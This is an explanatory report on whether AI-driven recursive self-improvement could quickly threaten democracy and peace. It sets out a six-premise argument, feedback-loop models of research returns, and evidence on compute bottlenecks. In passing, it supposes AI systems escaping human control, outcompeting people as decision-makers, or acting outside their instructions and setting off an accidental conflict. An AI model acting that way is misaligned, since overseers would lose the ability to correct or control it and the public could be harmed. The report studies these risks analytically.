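# Recursive Self-Improvement of AI as a Near-Term Threat to Democracy and Peace: The Arguments and the Evidence

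## What recursive self-improvement is, and how it could threaten democracy and peace

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers and speculative computer scientists. By 2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, were writing about it as part of their own work. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It warns that a system able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and admitted that it did not yet know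 how to take the process all the way safely.

The political worry is that if AI research accelerates sharply, a few people, one state or the AI systems themselves could gain power that elections, courts and military deterrence cannot check.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. That case, full recursive self-improvement, is the limit of the broad sense given at the start. The broad sense suits political questions better because much could go wrong while people are still involved.

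*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in recursive self-improvement to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. The word misleads people into picturing one program that rewrites its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the improving system can be a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. By that standard, a laboratory has not yet shown recursive improvement if it merely uses more AI each year, or if it improves a component that doesn't affect research ability.

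Improvement also has to be measured against some standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed, external test, usually with a person auditing the outcome. The survey distinguishes this from an open-ended process in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette (*Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*) that if each AI refines the definition of "better" for its successor, the systems a few generations later might be quite unlike the ones people started with.

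### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and a program adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Real training is messier, as the research institute Epoch AI has cautioned, but most of the debate relies on this two-stage description.

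Most of the labour goes into deciding what to put into these training runs. Researchers try ideas out on small models first, because a full run costs too much to use as a test. OpenAI lists the steps: design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the record of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the work between scientists, who form hypotheses and choose experiments, and engineers, who write the code, watch the runs and build the datasets.

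The improvements are often dull. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent speed up the training of a small chatbot. He had already cut the training time to just over two hours, and a week later it was down to one hour and 39 minutes. Among other changes, the agent had chosen better starting values and widened the span of text that the model attends to, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Karpathy thought none of the changes were especially novel, though he had missed them all himself.

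Every part of this uses compute, the computing power that trains models, runs experiments and runs finished models. A developer has to divide a limited supply among paying customers, the next training run and open-ended research. Better methods get more out of the same supply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, on one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Such gains are called algorithmic progress, and multiplying training compute by them gives effective compute. The loop runs most directly through algorithmic progress, because a more capable model helps find better methods, which then produce a more capable model on the same chips.

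### Degrees of self-improvement

AI can be involved in AI research to different degrees. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks this research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Ratings 2 to 5 correspond roughly to the four degrees that matter here.

At the lowest of these levels, a researcher directs the work and reviews everything, while AI speeds up parts of it. For example, Anthropic's security engineers gave the company's coding tool the error records from a malfunction, together with the documentation. By the company's own account, which Toner and colleagues quote, problems that had taken 10 to 15 minutes of reading through code then took about a third as long.

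A system can also carry out whole research tasks under direction. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that what it calls an automated research intern could do this for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to figures released with the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long over the preceding six months. People also still set the research priorities.

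When AI leads a project, people supply a goal and then supervise. In April 2026 Anthropic published a case in which a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research by August 2026 but was not working with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

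The only examples of full recursive self-improvement are hypothetical. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which each version of Claude builds the next. Such a system would have to identify what needs improving, decide what work that requires, and develop, test and deploy the solution, all without people. It could still depend on people for electricity and chips.

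### Good's argument and its successors

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, so that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

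Good was more hopeful about this than later readers, who tend to take it as a warning. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he spent most of it on how the brain might represent meaning, because he thought designing the machine would require a better understanding of brains or of thought. He did add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Nick Bostrom kept when he quoted the passage in a book excerpted on Bookmate. Good's argument also doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". It shows that a better designer could produce a better design, but not how large each step would be or whether the next would come faster or slower.

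Three later writers worked on that gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use every gain to improve it further, and he expected an abrupt leap. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the case as a series of explicit premises, leading from human-level AI to AI beyond the human level and then far beyond it. Each step holds unless a "defeater", such as a disaster or a deliberate choice, intervenes. Bostrom, also a philosopher, considered the speed of the change in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the rate as the effort and skill applied to improving the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. He concluded that a project that pulled ahead quickly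 enough might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead sufficient to dominate the world.

### What would count as harm

Democratic institutions let citizens choose the people who govern them, restrain those people in office and remove them. The most obvious harm to these institutions is a seizure of power, in which a person or group breaks constitutional rules to take or keep control of the state. AI could do work for them that once required the consent of many officials and soldiers.

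Oversight can also fail without any change in the law. Legislators, judges and regulators may keep their powers to question and forbid, yet lack the information, expertise or time to use them. Toner and colleagues think this could result from a widening gap between the models that companies use internally and those that the public can examine. Such a gap would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks and would shift power towards the companies.

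Elected bodies could also become irrelevant without a coup or secrecy. Parliament would still sit and vote, but a company or automated systems would make the decisions that shape people's lives. In one scenario that the physicist Max Tegmark gave *The Economist*, AI systems outcompete people as decision-makers in government and commerce. Job losses and a flood of machine-written propaganda are serious, but they are threats to democracy only where they weaken citizens' ability to choose, restrain or remove their rulers.

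Harm to peace means war, or a marked rise in the chance of it. Recursive self-improvement could give a state a motive for a preventive attack, which is an attack made because the state expects to be weaker later. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of AI progress into months. A small lead could then matter much more, and a rival six months behind might expect never to catch up.

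In an arms race, each state speeds up because the others do, and accepts risks it would otherwise refuse. Governments already treat frontier models as strategic goods. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Accidental conflict, a war that no government planned, could begin if an AI system acts outside its instructions or officials mistake a malfunction for an attack. Zittrain worries that failures could snowball as general-purpose AI enters operations as varied as moving money and deploying armed forces.

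### The argument in six premises

The case that recursive self-improvement threatens democracy and peace in the near term runs as follows.

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up compounds: better models do more of the research that produces still better models, so each round of progress makes the next one faster.
3. Nothing stops the compounding early. Scarce compute, slow experiments, ideas that grow harder to find and work that only people can do may all slow it, but none halts it before AI capabilities have grown enormously.
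4. This happens within a few years, while governments still have roughly the laws, staff and alliances they have now.
5. The gains reach few hands, or the systems escape human control.
6. Democratic institutions and rival states cannot adjust in time.

Toner and colleagues describe observers who accept the first premise but reject the rest. These observers compare AI research tools to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which are useful but do not cause a runaway loop. Others may accept that progress feeds on itself but expect this effect to fade. Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI research is fully automated, no explosion need follow if returns diminish or a bottleneck breaks the loop. Someone who accepts the first three premises may still not expect an explosion until the 2040s. Someone who also accepts the fourth may expect competition to spread the benefits widely,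 or trust institutions to react faster under pressure than they usually do.

The full argument requires all six premises to be true, so a reader who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together a chance of about 26%.

That figure would not be an upper limit on the danger, however, because some of the harms require only some of the premises. In one future that Anthropic sketches, people still choose the research directions and judge the results, so full recursive self-improvement does not occur. Even so, a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more, and a government can use the same gain in productivity to watch its whole population. The threat to peace requires even less, because an arms race or a preventive attack depends on what governments believe about the second, third and fourth premises, and they may act on false beliefs.

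## When a feedback loop in AI research would speed up and when it would fade

The second of the six premises is that the speed-up compounds. It will compound only if the research effort supplied by better AI grows faster than the effort each further improvement takes. Each improvement takes more effort than the last because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

### A simple model of the loop

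Eth and Davidson give a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing that each researcher needs, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to reach it. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress fades because each halving takes three times as many papers as the last but only doubles the number of researchers.

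If each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later step takes three-quarters as long as the one before it, so progress accelerates.

The general version needs two quantities. Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI systems do with a given amount of compute. Let I stand for all the research effort that has gone into AI software to date. The model assumes that every doubling of I brings a fixed number of doublings of S. That number is r, the returns to research. If S and I both start at 1, then

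S = I^r

With r = 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the total effort. In general, efficiency S doubles when total effort I grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one.

While people do the research, the supply of effort depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of compute, the supply depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research per month out of the same chips. In symbols, dI/dt = kS, where k is a constant. After one doubling, then, the next takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, and the AI systems supply effort twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives

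time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the ratio is 1 and software efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

The table applies the formula, assuming the first doubling takes six months. Its last two columns give the time for ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient.

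| r | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months | Ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 20 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 38 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years | 4.5 years |

Small differences in r take time to show. After two years, the path with r = 1.2 is only about one doubling ahead of the path with r = 1, and an outside observer with noisy data could easily confuse the two.

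The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. Forethought estimates roughly six months per doubling for human-led research. That lies between the two figures it draws on, which are about eight months for the efficiency of training language models (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months) and just under four months for the cost of running them. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for GPT-2 implies about nine months per doubling. Full automation would probably make the first doubling much shorter, because the chips that trained a frontier model could then run a huge number of copies of it. Eth and Davidson's rough estimate for that stage is a month or two.

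Even a fading loop is serious if it starts fast enough. At r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the first five doublings take about 300 days and make software about 30 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of present progress from software and hardware together, but it would start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

### Why the speed cannot become infinite

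In the model, when r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, they take about 20.5 months in total. The first ten take up nearly all of that time, and all the later ones together take less than three weeks.

No physical system can do this. A fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations per second, and any useful piece of research needs some minimum number of them. Close to that minimum, more effort yields no more efficiency, so r falls to zero. The equation treats r as a constant only for convenience. It also treats progress as continuous, but an improvement helps with further research only after a person or system has tested it and put it to use.

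The limit could still be far away. Forethought argues that humans are probably the first species on Earth clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible one. The first AI systems to automate AI research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, so there should be a lot of room to reduce that computation. These arguments make a limit just above human level unlikely, but they don't show where the limit is. The infinity in the equation is best read as meaning that the model stops applying at some point, possibly after enormous progress.

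### What the data say about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the definition concerns how software responds to effort and not who makes the effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth in productivity. With S for efficiency and E for research effort at a given moment, it reads

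(1/S) dS/dt = θ S^(−β) E^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how well research effort scales. When λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; when λ is below 1, some of their work duplicates or obstructs other work. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and r equals λ/β.

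When λ is 1, this model is the same as S = I^r. When λ is below 1, the threshold stays at r = 1, but the ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is closer to 1. Crowded research therefore makes progress speed up more gradually when r is above 1 and slow down more gradually when r is below 1.

The best data come from chess, because the open-source program Stockfish has detailed public records. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and converted each gain in strength into the extra computing that would have produced the same gain. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day on the platform where Stockfish's developers use trial games to check proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below the threshold of 1 but not by a statistically significant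 margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value exceeds 1.

Many rough estimates of r divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This shortcut can mislead, as it does in chess. For Stockfish, dividing 55% a year by 23% a year gives 2.4, which is almost three times the value from the full fit and on the other side of the threshold.

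For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a long period. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject and used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it using data. Two of the fields, SAT solvers and linear programming, are far from modern AI. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best allocation of resources under simple constraints.

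| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians exceed 1, but each rests on a single data point, so nobody can check whether the model fits. The SAT estimate, the only one whose whole range lies above 1, is especially crude. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling for hardware with one sentence from another paper's abstract, which says that algorithms have contributed at least as much progress as hardware.

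The figures for the AI fields don't match the model either. The computer vision figure concerns the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns the amount of practice it needs, but the model's loop depends on the cost of running a trained system. For these reasons, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain-language account of the same work, puts more weight on chess than on the other four fields combined, even though their medians are higher. It concludes that the data are consistent with a software explosion but are not strong evidence for one.

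Chess is not a direct guide to AI, however. The measure of effort for Stockfish counts tests run on computers, not hours of human thought. Its developers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising, in which case the results partly determined the effort.

Eth and Davidson give a higher range. They start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and report that preliminary work inside Epoch AI found values at least as high for language models. They raise the figure by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools. They suggest that another factor of two is plausible for new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture. Their best guess is an r between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, because past software gains came while researchers had more hardware for experiments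 every year.

The two upward adjustments rest on judgement, not measurement. One figure supporting them, an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, comes from dividing a 28% annual gain in efficiency by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers, the same shortcut that went wrong in chess. Eth and Davidson attach a strong warning to this figure. They conclude that an explosion through software alone is at least decently likely if hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

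Whether r, the returns to research labour, exceeds the threshold of 1 can depend on how much algorithmic progress is credited to hardware. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Greenblatt estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while research labour grows by a factor of 1.6 and hardware by a factor of 4. On these figures, r would be between about 2.3 and 3 if labour accounted for all of the progress, and close to zero if hardware accounted for nearly all of it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute about two-thirds of the weight among research inputs, which cuts the effective returns to labour roughly threefold and puts them below 1. It proposes that laboratories randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and measure how much smaller budgets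 slow their progress.

These estimates leave open whether r for AI software is above or below 1. Greenblatt's 50% looks more defensible than confidence in either direction. A developer's internal records could change that figure more than another analysis of public data could.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors showed that the United States needed ever more researchers to sustain its economic growth. According to Erdil and colleagues, productivity rose by 1.4% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research inputs rose by more than 5% a year. Bloom's central estimate for the whole economy corresponds to an r of about 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last, and a loop like the one in the model would fade at once.

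This is evidence that r can be very low. But r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so someone who accepts an estimate of r above 1 and then raises this as an objection counts the same effect twice. In the equation, r is λ divided by β, and ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. If they did not get harder to find, r would be infinite. Even in the fastest row of the first table, where r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much effort as the one before. The loop accelerates there only because the supply of effort doubles in the meantime.

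A low r for the economy also does not imply a low r for a single technology. Progress in computer chips required rapidly growing research budgets, yet an earlier estimate by Davidson puts r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Forethought reports this estimate but cautions that it may be somewhat high.

Erdil and colleagues also question how informative the economy-wide data are. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.97, so 67 years of data can separate λ from β only about as well as three independent observations could. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the data, they got an r of about 0.25, close to Bloom's figure, but they could not rule out statistically that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

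The stronger version of the sceptical argument is that r will fall. Past researchers could find easy improvements each time larger computers let them work at a new scale, but a loop on fixed hardware would not have these. Returns must also fall as software approaches its limits. Eth and Davidson accept both points, and note that an explosion is therefore more likely if full automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to decline.

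### How large an explosion could be

The value of r and the length of the first doubling determine how fast the loop moves, while the ceiling determines how large the total gain can be. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over three years and, if the ceiling allows it, a million times as efficient one year after that. If r declined smoothly near the ceiling, these gains would take longer, but the basic pattern would remain.

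In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden handle the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they consider plausible. One input is the distance to the ceiling, for which the evidence is thin. To estimate it, they interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had reviewers check the results.

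In a reply to readers, one of the authors called these estimates especially speculative and acknowledged that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumes. The author also accepted as fair the criticism that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also make a low ceiling more likely, so the simulated probabilities are better evidence of how the assumptions interact than of how likely any outcome is.

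### Loops through chips

Holding the stock of compute fixed isolates the effect of software, but developers will probably keep buying chips once AI can do their research. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software one. In one, AI improves chip design, and in the other, it expands chip production. In practice, the three loops differ in how long an improvement takes to affect further research.

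Software has the shortest delay because a better method can run on existing chips. Developers still have to test the method and often train a new model, which can occupy large data centres for several months. Training time might shrink as methods improve. In an example from Forethought, a training run takes two months and efficiency rises thirtyfold. The developer could use a factor of three to finish the run in about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A shortage of compute for experiments may be a harder obstacle.

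A better chip design speeds up AI research only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. Expanding production takes longer still, because it requires new factories, specialised machines and power supplies. Cheap and abundant AI labour could shorten the planning and engineering, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive.

The wider loops make up for this because their threshold for acceleration is easier to reach. If AI improves both software and chips, research effort grows with the product of the two, and their returns add together. Suppose each doubling of total effort brings 0.7 doublings in software efficiency and 0.5 in chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but their combined value is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. Making more chips also helps, since twice as many chips can run twice as many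 AI researchers without any new ideas. Epoch AI therefore considers runaway growth much harder to achieve through software alone than through software and hardware together.

An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop faded, but the timing would change. Davidson and colleagues expect the loops through chips to start more gradually but possibly lead to very fast development later, with room for effective compute to grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. They also expect that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, whereas one that depended on chip factories and their suppliers would involve many countries and industries.

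## What could hold the loop back: compute, experiments and work that AI cannot do

In the simple model of the loop, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. But AI research also needs compute for experiments, calendar time, data and human decisions, and better software does not automatically supply more of these. The third premise holds only if AI can improve by a very large amount before shortages of these inputs slow it down.

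### More researchers, the same number of experiments

If a laboratory's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, each AI researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments as before. How much faster the laboratory progressed would depend on how far thinking could replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs.

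The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the inputs. Let K be compute for experiments, L the labour of people and AI systems, and F the resulting research effort, each set to 1 at today's level. Then

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. If γ is two-thirds, the thousandfold workforce makes research effort ten times as large. More labour always increases research effort, but by less and less.

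The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") adds a setting for how easily one input replaces the other:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however much labour is added. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

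The cap depends heavily on σ. The table shows how far research effort can grow if labour becomes unlimited and compute stays at today's level.

| σ | Cap if compute has half the weight | Cap if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | none | none |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates a maximum speed-up of about 30 times for a case like the third row, with ρ at −0.2. It also quotes sceptical researchers at Epoch AI, who argue that if the inputs are complements, an acceleration driven by software "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". They concede that they know of no good estimate of how strongly the inputs complement each other.

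That concession matters a great deal. Suppose r is 1 and today's researchers would need six months to double software efficiency. If their effort became 32 times as large and stayed there, software would be about 65 times as efficient after a year, compared with four times if efficiency kept doubling every six months. If their effort only doubled, software would be about five times as efficient, only slightly better than four. Both cases have a compute bottleneck, so a bottleneck would reassure a government only if it kept the increase in effort small.

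The formula also treats labour and compute alike. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, it implies that today's staff could work at most 32 times as fast with unlimited compute. Anyone who finds that limit too low also has reason to doubt the formula's limit on the gains from adding labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how the threshold for an explosion depends on σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, the threshold stays at r = 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 3 if compute's weight, γ, is two-thirds. If they are complements, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

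They then estimate σ from wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On this evidence σ is 2.58, so the inputs are strong substitutes.

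Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to grow with the frontier model, so it divides research compute by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result reverses because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Experiments near the frontier therefore became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a rising share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they cannot replace an input whose price is rising.

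Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive.

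More efficient code only partly solves the problem. If a new method cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But if the laboratory also uses the method to train a larger frontier model, and ideas need testing near that scale, the experiments have to grow as well. How much efficiency helps therefore depends largely on whether small experiments predict results in large models.

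The world's AI computing capacity is also growing, about 3.3-fold a year according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A laboratory short of compute would therefore still progress, at a pace set largely by its suppliers. That pace could drop, since local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Better choices of experiment

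A good researcher gets more from each experiment by picking informative ones and abandoning the rest early. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much this helps by holding compute fixed and changing only the researcher. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or pretraining a small language model. The researcher, a person or an AI model, described each experiment in words, and the same AI programmer carried it out every time. Each researcher had 40 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip. At least two human experts attempted each task, 24 in all, and the best attempt set the standard.

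The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with less than half as much compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months afterward. The quality of the final result, however, doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

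This is evidence against a σ near zero, at least for small experiments, because if thought could not replace compute at all, a better researcher on the same chip would gain nothing. Part of the gain may come from skipping experiments whose results the researcher can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the test. The models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the lowest error that random noise allows.

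But the tasks favoured the models, because each had a quick, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. One chip for 40 hours is also far less compute than the near-frontier experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second specification require.

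Having the same model think more helped less clearly. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting idle. This cost 53% more and raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers less support for the loop. In this public contest, people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. By April 2026, AI agents had made four of the recent contributions, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement by people would cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress roughly levelled off once a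 run had cost a few thousand dollars. The data on agents' progress come from a single run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not cover people and AI working together, which is the usual arrangement.

OpenAI's use of its own compute also suggests that it thought more AI labour was worth chips it could have used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, though the figure alone doesn't show how small the share was at the start.

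An experiment that varied both labour and compute at frontier scale would be far more informative. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as compute budgets, and suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* identifies cost as a practical obstacle, because testing whether a method works at frontier scale means paying for a frontier training run.

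### Methods that pay off only at scale

Even if AI systems find better methods with little compute, those methods may need ever larger training runs to deliver their benefits. An earlier estimate put the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

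They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see how much compute it saves. On a small language model, most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a factor of 7.9, because the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

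They next trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one step at a time, and the Transformer is the 2017 design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage thus grows with compute, while most of the other changes helped by about the same factor at every size.

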